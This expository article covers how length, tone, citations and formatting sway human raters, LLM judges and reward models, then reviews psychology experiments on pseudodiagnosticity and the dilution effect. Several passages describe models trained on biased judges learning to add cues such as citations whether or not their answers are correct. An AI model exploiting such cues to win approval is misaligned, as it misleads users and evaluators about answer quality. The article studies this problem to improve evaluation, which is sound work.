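# Non-diagnostic cues in the judging of AI outputs: how length, tone, citations and formatting sway human raters and reward models

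## What makes a feature of an answer diagnostic?

Developers of AI chat systems measure and improve their models largely by comparing answers. A user types a request (the prompt), the system produces two answers, and a judge picks the better one. Many such picks can be combined to rank rival models on a leaderboard or to help train the next model.

Training a model on a judge's verdicts works only as well as the judge does, and the judge often cannot check the answers. A person comparing two explanations of a drug interaction may know no pharmacology and have only two minutes, but can see at a glance that one answer is longer, sounds more confident, or has citations and tidy headings. Such a feature, or cue, is non-diagnostic if it appears about equally often in good and bad answers once the relevant content is held constant. A judge who relies on a non-diagnostic cue rewards something other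 than quality, and a model that learns from this judge will learn to produce that cue.

### From one comparison to a trained model

A rater is a person who scores or compares AI answers. Raters include paid annotators with written instructions, specialists such as doctors, and members of the public who vote on comparison websites. Each vote leaves a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, and a collection of these records is called preference data.

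Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the "chosen" answer was only preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may also reward a wrong answer for its confidence. For some prompts, correctness is not relevant, as in Lambert's example of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish.

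Human votes are slow and expensive, so developers fit a reward model to them. This is a language model with a modified output, which gives a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

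The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward is not an absolute measure of anything. The difference r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the odds that the judge will prefer A, whatever the judge's reasons, and the formula has no term for truth. If raters lean towards answers with headings, the model fits the data better when headings raise the reward.

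An LLM judge does the same job in words. Developers prompt a language model with instructions, the question and both answers, and it writes a short comparison and a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt of this kind from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It includes two instructions that are hard to follow together: to consider the "level of detail" of the answers and, a few lines later, not to let their length influence the evaluation.

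In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. The first model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. Best-of-N selection is simpler and changes no weights. The model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one.

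When software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can train models directly on the results of the check. Preferences therefore matter most where no such check exists, and judges also have the least evidence to work with in those cases.

### Diagnostic value

Bayes' rule gives an exact sense to the idea that a feature "tells you something". Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, a paper on how people search for evidence, use its odds form. Applied to a cue and the correctness of an answer, it reads

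P(correct | cue) / P(wrong | cue) = P(correct) / P(wrong) × P(cue | correct) / P(cue | wrong)

The odds that an answer is correct, given that it shows the cue, equal the odds before seeing the cue multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the cue in a correct answer divided by its probability in a wrong one. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the answer is correct, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the ratio is exactly 1, the odds don't change and the cue has no diagnostic value.

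Take an example with invented numbers. Half of a model's answers to some set of questions are correct, so belief starts at 50%.

| Feature of the answer | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains citations | 80% | 76% | 1.05 | 51% |
| It contains a quotation that proves genuine when someone looks it up | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |

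Citations are weak evidence that an answer is correct, because 80% of correct answers have them and so do 76% of wrong ones. They look like a better sign than the checked quotation only if one stops at the first column of figures, a habit psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity. It would take about 24 independent cues as weak as citations to shift belief as much as the one checked quotation does.

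Crupi and colleagues also caution that strong evidence need not make a hypothesis probable, and that it can be rare. If only 10% of the model's answers were correct, the checked quotation would raise the probability that an answer is correct to just 28%. A genuine quotation found in 7% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones would still have the same ratio of 3.5.

Comparing two answers changes the arithmetic a little. Suppose that exactly one answer is correct, only one has citations, and citations turn up independently in the two answers. The answer with citations is then the correct one 56% of the time, because the lack of citations in the other answer is also evidence. So even if judges always chose correctly, citations would predict the winner slightly better than chance, and training a reward model exploits whatever predicts the winner.

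### When a correlation with quality misleads

Length often goes with quality. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six AI configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and each graded every answer against the examiners' scoring guidance where any had been published. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. Sorting the answers by length alone would therefore predict their scores better than chance.

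Lin's other comparison suggests that a grader who has read the answer sheets learns nothing more from their length. Three of the six sheets came from one model family and averaged about 230 characters an answer; the other three came from another family and averaged about 520. The two groups earned nearly the same marks, 0.875 and 0.868 of the maximum, and the best sheet (0.934) and the worst (0.790) were both among the short ones. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, an answer that covers more of the required points is both longer and better, so length indicates completeness there but not across writing styles. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox.

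The likelihood ratio for length is above 1 when the grader knows only the answer's length, and falls to 1 once the grader knows which points the answer covers. That is why the definition of a non-diagnostic cue holds the content constant. Lin's evidence that the ratio falls to 1 is only suggestive. It covers just two model families, so slightly weaker content in the longer answers could mask a small advantage for length. For 16 of the 24 questions, the graders could also consult an official answer, which raters of chatbots seldom have.

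A likelihood ratio also depends on the hypothesis, and "the user will like this answer" is a different hypothesis from "this answer is right". In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind comparisons of AI answers to medical questions from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians rarely preferred an answer they had scored as less accurate (2.1%). But in 39.0% they scored the preferred answer no higher than the other for accuracy, and in 46.0% no higher for harmlessness. A statistical model that used length, clarity and completeness fitted their choices slightly better than one that used accuracy and harmlessness (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551).

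Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but their figures also allow a milder reading. "No more accurate" includes ties, and a doctor choosing between two equally accurate answers does well to take the clearer one. Completeness is also more than a surface feature, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is dangerous. Still, a feature can predict a clinician's choice well without being good evidence that the chosen answer is safe.

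Whether a feature is diagnostic also depends on the mix of answers being judged. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that they favour the more informative answer. In the original test set, the more informative answer was wrong 32% of the time, so a judge that always chose it would have scored 68%. The models scored above 65%. When the researchers resampled the test set so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the models' accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. Much of their original accuracy had come from a cue that was useful only because of how the test set happened to be composed.

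Training deliberately changes the mix of answers a model produces. To continue the invented example, suppose that citations once appeared in 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. That ratio of 2 is enough to raise a judge's belief that an answer is correct from 50% to 67%, so judges sensibly learn to favour citations. Developers then train the model on those judges' preferences, it adds citations to most of its answers, and the shares become 80% and 76%. The judges still favour citations, but citations now barely indicate whether an answer is correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that a check before training can miss this because developers measure how a reward depends on a feature in one collection of answers, and training moves the model to a different collection.

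### Is style part of quality?

So far we have treated length and layout as distractions. Lambert defends them in an appendix to the textbook, against the old complaint that RLHF is "just style transfer". Lambert argues that style is inseparable from information, which is why a retold story can become a new bestseller. Meta's Llama 3 chat models scored very high on Arena, a site where the public votes between models, and Lambert attributes this to a more enjoyable personality. Even if training only made models more fun to use, it would still add value. Lambert also praises the Llama models for being succinct, so a preference for style is not always a preference for length.

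When people or models favour longer answers, they may be favouring what the extra length contains. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this using GPT-4, then a leading model, as both writer and judge. They had it write answers in various styles and compared these with its ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate meant no difference. Answers repeated three times, which were longer but no more informative, won less than half the time, as did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

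This does not show that long answers are better. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and a fabricated detail can be as unpredictable as a true one. In one of their examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while the human chose a much shorter one.

Tone is a harder case, because its proper value depends on correctness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a sound reward model should rank four versions of an answer, from best to worst: a correct answer stated plainly, a correct answer with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but…"), a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer stated plainly. On this ranking, a judge should not ignore tone, since a hedge on a wrong answer helps the user. But the judge has to know whether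 the answer is right before deciding whether a hedge should raise or lower the score. Tone is evidence of correctness by itself only if the model's hedges reliably accompany its mistakes.

The defence of style holds when the reader gets something from the feature itself. Numbered steps help someone repairing a bicycle, a table helps someone comparing prices, and an extra paragraph is useful if it contains the warning about side effects. The defence also holds for the goldfish poems, where there are no facts to check. It fails when the judge relies on the feature instead of checking the answer. Lambert concedes that longer answers can feel more thorough or even more trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly.

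A vote alone does not show which of these happened. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, says that stylistic bias is hard to separate from genuine user preference, and that some visitors may not read both answers carefully before voting.

Fein and colleagues propose a workable standard for length. They ask only that length make no difference to the reward once correctness is held constant, so that wordiness alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. Defenders of style can accept this last requirement without agreeing that length should be ignored when both answers are correct. A user may reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct answers, or the one with a worked example, and a reward model should reflect that preference.

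### Bias and error

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction between quality and cue as a formula. Let Q stand for how well each answer does the task, Z for attributes that have no bearing on the task, and C for the context of the judgement, such as the order of the answers or a note that 90% of people favour one of them. An ideal verdict depends only on quality, so it has the form f(Q), but actual verdicts have the form f(Q, Z, C). A judge is biased if changes in Z or C systematically shift the verdict while Q stays the same. Misjudging Q through lack of knowledge or poor reasoning counts as error rather than bias.

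Their examples show the difference between error and bias. One answer gives the square root of 36 as 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge who accepts this has made an error, since nothing irrelevant swayed the judgment. Another answer claims that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 and cites the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4), which does not exist. A judge who gets the comparison right without the citation but wrong with it is showing bias.

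Zhou and colleagues separate bias from error by taking the verdicts that a judge first got right and counting how many turn wrong when they add the cue. Two reward models they tested each picked the better answer in about 83% of unaltered pairs, but the cue flipped 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and only 11.4% of the other's. A judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs is therefore a poor guide to how easily cues sway it.

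The two failings are not independent, though. A judge that knows 0.9 is greater than 0.11 can decide from the content, and a citation should not change its verdict, but a judge that doesn't know has only the cue to go on, so even a weak cue decides the verdict. Ignorance also makes bias harder to measure, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, and half of those correct verdicts would flip on a second guess without any bias. Zhou and colleagues therefore count flips in both directions. For the older model GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and only 118 went the other way, so the cue did bias its verdicts. For the steadier of the two reward models, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance.

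The formula also doesn't specify what belongs in Q. Zhou and colleagues class attractive formatting and concrete detail as irrelevant attributes, while Lambert would count much of the same formatting as part of what the user wanted. Someone has to decide this before measuring anything. Keeping Q constant also takes judgement. After rewriting answers to add a cue, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check that the originally better answer was still better, and discarded the pairs that failed this check.

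## Do people look for evidence that separates two hypotheses?

A likelihood ratio needs two figures, so a judge who has only one must think to ask for the other. Since 1979 psychologists have tested whether people do ask, mostly with small puzzles that offer the missing figure. Participants scored so badly that the philosopher Stephen Stich cited the results as proof that people can be irrational. But thirty years after the first experiment, three researchers calculated that the choice participants made most often had usually been the best one available.

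### The pot and the two islands

Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo devised the original puzzle in 1979. *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981) reprints the wording of a later version. The participant plays an undersea explorer who has found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. It came from either Coral Island or Shell Island. Each island has registered about 1,000 pots, so neither is more likely to be the source at the start. A museum on each island has figures for the percentage of the island's pots that have each feature. The explorer may ask for two of these percentages and must then name an island.

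In the 1981 version, the stickers hid these figures, along with the matching ones for narrow mouths and straight handles:

| Feature of the pot | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handles | 52% | 58% |

The pot's wide mouth and curved handle are both more common on Shell Island than on Coral Island. An explorer who asks about both features only on Coral learns that most of its pots have wide mouths and slightly more than half have curved handles, so the pot seems to come from Coral. The likelihood ratio for Coral is 61/66, or 0.92, for the mouth and 52/58, or 0.90, for the handle. If the two features are independent, the ratios multiply to 0.83, and the probability that the pot came from Coral falls from 50% to 45%.

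An explorer who reads down the Shell column gets the right island, but by the same faulty method. Looking up mouths for Coral and handles for Shell is no better, since 61% and 58% then describe different features. The researchers who devised the task argued that only a row of the table is useful, because it alone gives both halves of a likelihood ratio. Most of their participants chose some other pair and named an island anyway. The researchers coined the term pseudodiagnosticity for this habit.

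Later versions give participants one percentage and let them see one more. Kern and Doherty gave this version to 65 senior medical students in 1982. The students read about a patient on a fictitious island who had a fever and a rash, and who had one of two equally common diseases, A or B. They also read that 84% of people with disease A get the rash. They could then uncover one other figure, which could be how often disease B causes the rash, how often disease A causes the fever, or how often disease B causes the fever. The first is the matching figure, because it completes the comparison between the two diseases. Each student did two such problems, and only 11 of the 65 chose the matching figure both times, compared with about seven expected if they had picked at random.

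Perhaps the students assumed that if 84% of patients with disease A have a rash, then 16% of patients with disease B must have one, so they had no need to ask. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) tested this in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*. They told 155 psychology students in bold type that the four percentages in each problem need not add up to 100, and that all of them might be 0% or all of them 100%. In one problem, a friend lives in a brick house worth over $100,000 on either Street X or Street Y, and 81% of the houses on Street X are worth that much. Students then chose which of the other three percentages to see. Across the problems, 45 chose the matching figure (the same feature for the rival hypothesis), 69 chose the second feature for the same hypothesis, and 41 chose the second feature for the rival. The 29% who chose the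 matching figure were a larger share than in most of the group's experiments, so the mistaken assumption may explain some of the earlier failures, but it can't explain most of them. Among students who reached the right conclusion, average confidence was about the same whichever figure they had chosen, at 67% to 69%.

### One hypothesis at a time

The size of the first figure people see greatly affects whether they look for evidence that separates two hypotheses. In a puzzle from Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan (1993), your sister owns a car of model X or model Y. You remember that it does over 25 miles per gallon and has had no major mechanical problems in two years, and you learn that 65% of model Xs do over 25 miles per gallon. According to *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection* (Tsiourpas, Vallée-Tourangeau and Kordoutis, 2010), only 26% of participants asked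 what share of model Ys do the same. When Mynatt and colleagues changed the 65% to 35%, most people asked for that figure.

Mynatt and colleagues explained both results by the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. They proposed that people test the hypothesis they believe, think about only one object at a time, and revise their beliefs using whatever bears on that object. People ask more about model X when a figure of 65% makes it look right. When the figure is 35%, model X looks wrong, so they turn to model Y, and its mileage becomes an obvious thing to ask about. On this account, the people who chose well at 35% understood likelihood ratios no better than those who chose badly at 65%.

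The "object" in this theory can also be a relation between two things, which helps to explain why people do much better when figures come in pairs. Skov and Sherman (1986) invented a planet inhabited by Gloms and Fizos and told participants how common various habits were in each species. For example, 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops, while 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos eat iron ore. Participants strongly preferred to ask an unidentified creature about habits with a wide gap between the species, such as wearing hula hoops. Chadwick and Doherty (1993) later used the same planet and found that people chose questions well when each came with its pair of percentages, but badly when they had to assemble the pair themselves.

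Doherty and colleagues separated the two skills in one of their 1996 experiments. They showed 62 students the following figures and told them that a certain creature was a Glom with all four features. The students had to choose four individual percentages to take back to a sceptical colleague.

| Pair | Gloms with the feature | Fizos with the feature | Likelihood ratio | Times students chose both figures |
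|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 35% | 2.4 | 20 |
| Second | 92% | 68% | 1.4 | 5 |
| Third | 41% | 7% | 5.9 | 19 |
| Fourth | 75% | 68% | 1.1 | 0 |

Half of the students (32) took back no complete pair. The most common selection, made by 18 of them, was the 7% figure for Fizos and the three Glom figures for the *other* features. The students who did choose pairs nearly always chose informative ones, and none chose 75% against 68%. They could recognise a good comparison, but most students didn't realise that a feature's percentage in one group has to be compared with its percentage in the other.

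The task is odd because persuading somebody is different from finding out the truth, and an advocate has reasons to leave out the other side's figures. In a related experiment, though, it helped to remind students that a high figure can have an equally high partner. All the students saw one completed pair before choosing. When its two figures were nearly equal (85% and 88%), 30% went on to choose only figures that completed comparisons, compared with about 15% when the two figures were far apart.

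*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports experiments in which medical professionals and undergraduates overlooked other possible causes when they predicted an effect from a cause, but not when they reasoned back from an effect to its cause. Working out where a pot came from, or which disease produced a rash, is reasoning of the second kind. The suggestion by Mynatt and colleagues that people can only think of one hypothesis at a time is therefore too sweeping. The two sets of results can both be right, because the participants in the cause-and-effect experiments judged probabilities and had no information to choose. People may readily think of a rival explanation without asking how well it predicts the evidence.

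### Can experience teach people to compare?

In their 1981 experiment, Doherty and colleagues recruited an introductory psychology class and got complete data from 167 students. Each student worked through four pots, with new features and percentages each time. The student peeled the stickers off two figures, named an island, and then peeled off another label to reveal the correct one. The researchers then told 87 students, the control group, to think about their choices. The other 80 also had to peel off a third sticker, so that they saw one complete comparison for every pot. A student who had read down the Coral column and concluded "Coral" might then see that wide mouths were even more common on Shell.

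| Share choosing a diagnostic pair | Pot 1 | Pot 2 | Pot 3 | Pot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 20% | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Group that saw a third figure | 26% | 55% | 65% | 71% |

Learning the right answer barely helped by itself, mainly because a bad method often succeeds when there are only two islands to choose from. In the published counts, summed over the first three pots, control students who had chosen a non-diagnostic pair still named the right island 113 times out of 190 (59%). Those who had chosen a diagnostic pair were right 65 times out of 71 (92%), but a student who sticks to one method never sees that contrast. The student sees only that the method worked, and success made students repeat what they had just done. All 41 control students who were right about the third pot after a non-diagnostic choice made another non-diagnostic choice on the fourth.

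On the first pot, 44 control students chose a non-diagnostic pair and got the island wrong. Only nine of them switched to a diagnostic pair for the second pot. Of the 35 who chose a non-diagnostic pair again, 25 happened to get the island right, and all 25 kept choosing non-diagnostic pairs to the end.

Seeing the third figure was not enough by itself either. Of the 20 students who saw it after getting the first pot right by luck, three switched. Of the 39 who saw it after a mistake, 22 did. These students knew from their mistake that something was wrong, and they could see from the third figure what they had left out. Students who had chosen a diagnostic pair, for whatever reason, seldom went back. No more than seven in the whole class did so between one pot and the next.

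Most students who chose the right figures didn't show that they knew why those figures were right. After the fourth pot, the students assessed the choices of three other divers. One had asked for figures on a diagonal of the table, one for a column and one for a row. For the first time, the students could also answer "can't tell". To count as understanding the principle, a student had to give that answer for the diagonal and the column, name the right island for the row, and say each time that figures for the same feature were needed from both islands. Of the 68 students who had chosen diagnostic pairs and named the right island for both of the last two pots, 26 passed, compared with two of the other 99.

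The third figure seems to have led students to make diagnostic choices without adding much to their understanding. Among the successful students, 18 of the 45 who had seen the figure could state the principle, compared with 8 of the 23 who hadn't. This is unsurprising, since students got feedback only on their choices. A student who had only noticed that reading across worked would have scored as well on the pots as one who understood likelihood ratios. The test of understanding was also strict, because one vague explanation was enough to fail it.

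In the example that Doherty and colleagues print, both rows favour the same island, so anyone who uncovers either row and reads it properly must be right. This makes the diagnostic method easier to use than it may be with real features, which can point in opposite directions. The experiment also did not test whether students would apply the lesson to a different kind of problem, which the researchers left to later work.

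### Buying a car instead of identifying one

Changing the story made people more likely to ask for the matching figure, even without training. Mynatt and colleagues gave other participants the same percentages, but in a story where they were thinking of buying a model X or a model Y and cared about petrol consumption and reliability. Of these participants, 51% asked for the matching figure, compared with 26% of those trying to identify a sister's car. The researchers attributed the difference to buyers wanting low petrol consumption for its own sake, whereas someone identifying a car uses it only as a clue.

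Girotto, Evans and Legrenzi (1996) suspected that the wording had caused the difference. The original story about the sister described one particular car, while the story about buying named two things to compare. When they swapped these emphases, the result reversed, and the story about the sister produced more diagnostic choices. In a further experiment they gave no first figure and let people choose any two of the four figures, and 58% chose a diagnostic pair. But 51% chose the first two items on the list, which happened to be a diagnostic pair, and only 7% chose the other diagnostic pair, so many may have just picked from the top.

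Tsiourpas and colleagues tried to settle the matter with 200 students, 50 for each of four versions, none of which supplied a first figure. In each of the two versions about a decision, 66% chose a diagnostic pair. In the two versions about the sister's car, which differed only in the order of the list, 44% and 28% did. Choosing two items at random would give 33%. The 28% came from the same wording and order that had produced 58% for Girotto and colleagues, so that result did not replicate. Students again did better on the decision versions, but raising the stakes made no difference. They did equally well on a long story about an engineer whose career depended on the choice and a plain story about buying a car.

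This probably doesn't reflect better reasoning about evidence. In the two decision versions, 48 of the 66 diagnostic pairs compared the cars on reliability. People who have to choose a car apparently pick the quality they care about most and see which car has more of it. This gives them a complete comparison without any thought of likelihood ratios. They also have no hidden fact to work out, since neither car is the "true" one.

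A feature's importance seems to matter in the same way when there is a fact to establish. The experiment in *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) varied how relevant the first feature was, and this determined whether participants asked for the matching figure or for something else. Much of the difference between good and bad performance may therefore come from which feature holds people's attention.

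### Was the popular choice a mistake?

Asking for more about the same hypothesis is sometimes right. Doherty and colleagues gave an example in a 1996 paper. A tree with reddish, oval leaves is either a Canadian birch or an American birch, and you know that Canadian birches have oval leaves. You may ask one more question. If you ask about the shape of American birch leaves and they are also oval, you still can't identify the tree. If you ask about the colour of Canadian birch leaves, either answer identifies it, provided that colour or shape distinguishes the two species at all. Across eight problems like this, 96 students preferred to ask more about the same hypothesis by about five to one. The researchers accepted that this was the best choice in these problems.

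Feeney, Evans and Clibbens (1997), in *Probabilities, Utilities and Hypothesis Testing*, added that the value of asking about the second hypothesis depends on how rare the first feature is. If your sister's car has a radio and you know that model Xs have radios, asking whether model Ys have them is nearly pointless, because they almost certainly do. If the feature is instead a top speed of over 165 miles per hour, model Ys probably lack it, and asking is likely to settle which model she has. In their experiment with 96 students, people's choices followed this logic. Feeney and colleagues also argued that giving people a first figure changes which second one is best, but they still thought a diagnostic pair is always correct for people who start with no figures.

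Crupi and colleagues worked out what this means for the standard puzzle with percentages. They assumed that the person wants to name the right hypothesis as often as possible. They also assumed that the two hypotheses start out equally probable and that the two features are independent within each hypothesis. In their model, each hidden percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others.

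Under these assumptions, even a single figure is informative. If 65% of model Xs do over 25 miles per gallon, the unknown figure for model Ys is 50% on average, and the probability that the sister owns a model X is

0.65 / (0.65 + 0.50) = 57%

A second figure is useful only if it might change the person's mind. Suppose the person asks about the reliability of model X and learns that just 10% go two years without major problems. The evidence then has a weight of 0.65 × 0.10 for model X and 0.50 × 0.50 for model Y, so the person switches to model Y with 79% confidence. If the person instead asks for the matching figure and learns that 90% of model Ys have the required mileage, they also switch to model Y, but with only 58% confidence (0.90 divided by the sum of 0.65 and 0.90).

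The chance of naming the right hypothesis after each choice is an average over every possible answer. The first two rows of the table follow from the gains that Crupi and colleagues report, and the last comes from applying their formulas to Kern and Doherty's study of medical students.

| First figure | Accuracy with no second figure | After asking for the second feature, same hypothesis | After asking for the matching figure |
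|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (car) | 59% | 62% | 66% |
| 65% (car) | 57% | 65% | 62% |
| 84% (rash) | 63% | 68% | 64% |

The best choice changes as the first figure crosses 50%, and most people's choice changed there too. Asking for the second feature under the rival hypothesis, the diagonal choice, is exactly as useful as asking for the matching figure. For the medical students, the choice counted as correct would have raised expected accuracy by only one percentage point.

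The argument applies more widely than Feeney and colleagues thought. In the original island puzzle, people start with no percentages and choose two. Under the same assumptions, choosing two figures from one island gives an expected accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 66.7% for a diagnostic pair. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it means the original participants weren't wasting their choices.

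The calculation depends on the assumption that the hidden percentages are unrelated. Crupi and colleagues defend this assumption because the experimenters deliberately used abstract labels, such as "disease A", to keep background knowledge out of the puzzles. Outside the laboratory, a feature that is common under one hypothesis is often common under the other. Most cars have radios, whoever made them, and a chatbot that adds citations to its correct answers probably adds them to its wrong ones. The more closely the two percentages move together, the less one learns from a high figure for one hypothesis, and the more useful the matching figure for the other is by comparison. The calculation therefore supports the participants' choices in the puzzles, but it doesn't justify the same habit when the percentages are related.

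People's choices didn't always match the calculation, either. In a 1988 study by Wolf, Gruppen and Billi, which Crupi and colleagues discuss, young doctors saw a first figure of 58%. Asking for another figure about the same hypothesis was slightly better, but 58% of the doctors asked for the matching figure for the other hypothesis. Crupi and colleagues don't claim that people perform these calculations, and they allow that participants may just ask about whichever hypothesis looks likelier at the moment. That habit leads to much the same choices as the full calculation, so the standard experiments can't distinguish people who reason soundly from people who follow the habit. Crupi and colleagues describe the evidence for the bias as non-diagnostic.

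### The reply, and what survives

Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter answered in 2010 by analyzing the range of probabilities that the known figures allow, instead of the average. They concluded that the popular choice widens the range of possible beliefs, while the matching figure is diagnostic.

The car puzzle shows how that can happen. If we know only the 65% mileage figure for model X, the figure for model Y could be anything, so the probability that the car is a model X lies somewhere between 39% and 100%. Asking for model Y's mileage figure reduces this range to a single number. Asking about the reliability of model X brings in another unknown, the reliability of model Y. If the answer is again 65%, the range grows to between 30% and 100%. A critic can reply that this second unknown was there from the start, because the puzzle says that the sister's car has been reliable. The dispute is partly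 about whether someone who knows nothing about a percentage should treat every value as equally likely, a question on which statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed.

Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, point out that the reply offered a new analysis rather than defending the original argument as it stood. Crupi was a party to the dispute, and Tweney and colleagues still held that the popular choice was wrong. But neither side now defends the simple claim that a figure is worthless without its partner.

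Anderson and Doherty (2023), in *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions*, tried to avoid the dispute by showing people no percentages. In three studies, people still tended to seek non-diagnostic information, and individuals were somewhat consistent in which kind they preferred. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on a high first figure making one hypothesis look good. It is harder to say whether this tendency is an error. Even without figures, the even-spread calculation gives the same-hypothesis choice its advantage of about one percentage point, though such a small advantage is unlikely to explain anyone's preference.

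Better evidence of a real failing comes from an experiment that did not limit how many questions participants could ask. Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff (1983) described a party attended only by university professors and business executives, where one guest belongs to the Bear's Club. Participants had to say which statistics would help them work out the guest's profession. One was the percentage of the executives at the party who belong to the club. This is one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio, so it is relevant on any analysis. Between 34.5% and 78% of participants counted it as relevant, depending on how the researchers set the task. Crupi and colleagues accept this result as a departure from Bayes' rule.

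Together with the students who ended up with unmatched figures for Gloms, this suggests that many people don't recognise the second percentage as evidence about the hypothesis they have in mind. They can usually use it when someone shows it to them alongside the first. Often nobody does, and sometimes people can't get it from their own experience. Doherty and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes about clinicians who say they can identify child abusers because they have worked with hundreds of them. Such a clinician may know well how often abusers show a certain sign. To know whether the sign means anything, the clinician would also need experience of people who seem to be abusers but aren't, and those people rarely come to the clinic.

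## How does irrelevant information change a judgement?

In the puzzles about pots and cars, people had to decide which information to ask for. Someone judging a finished answer already sees all the information, relevant or not, and has to decide how much each part should count. Information with a likelihood ratio of 1 should count for nothing, but in experiments it often changes people's judgements.

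### The dilution effect

In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades. People who learned only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions. Others also learned facts that a separate group had rated as completely irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept. Their predictions were closer to the average, sometimes much closer, a result known as the dilution effect.

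Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates, who predicted the grade average of a student called Robert. The researchers told them to answer 3.0, the rough average at the University of California, Berkeley, if they had no useful information. When participants knew only Robert's study hours, their predictions were on average 0.575 away from 3.0. When they also read that he was honest, cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, the added facts cut the effect of his study hours almost in half, leaving predictions on average 0.315 away from 3.0.

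Tetlock and Boettger guarded against the possibility that a cheerful tennis player simply sounds like an average student. They used only facts that at least 80% of a separate group judged worthless for predicting grades, and another 40 people confirmed that the facts didn't suggest average grades.

### Averaging where Bayes' rule multiplies

One explanation is that people average pieces of evidence instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment by Shanteau that illustrates the difference. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, replacing each bead before drawing the next. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the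 mostly white box.

A white bead has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, in favour of that box, and a red bead has a ratio of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The ratios for two white beads multiply to 5.4, which raises the probability from 50% to 84%. The ratios for one white and one red bead multiply to exactly 1, so drawing that pair should not change the probability. A person might instead treat each white bead as a vote for 70% and each red bead as a vote for 30%, and average the votes.

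| Beads drawn so far | Bayes' rule | Averaging | Participants' mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 70% | 69.3% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 60% | 64.0% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 57% | 60.6% |

The participants' estimates fell much as averaging predicts, though less steeply.

Averaging also implies that weak evidence *for* a conclusion can reduce belief in it. Hotaling and colleagues give the example of a trial in which one witness is sure she saw the defendant rob a bank, and another saw only a man of the same height and race. Suppose their testimony has likelihood ratios of 9 and 2, and the prior probability of guilt is 50%. The first witness alone raises it to 90%, and both together should raise it to 95%. The second witness alone would justify 67%, so someone who averages the 90% and the 67% arrives at 78%. People usually do judge guilt to be less likely after hearing such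 a second witness.

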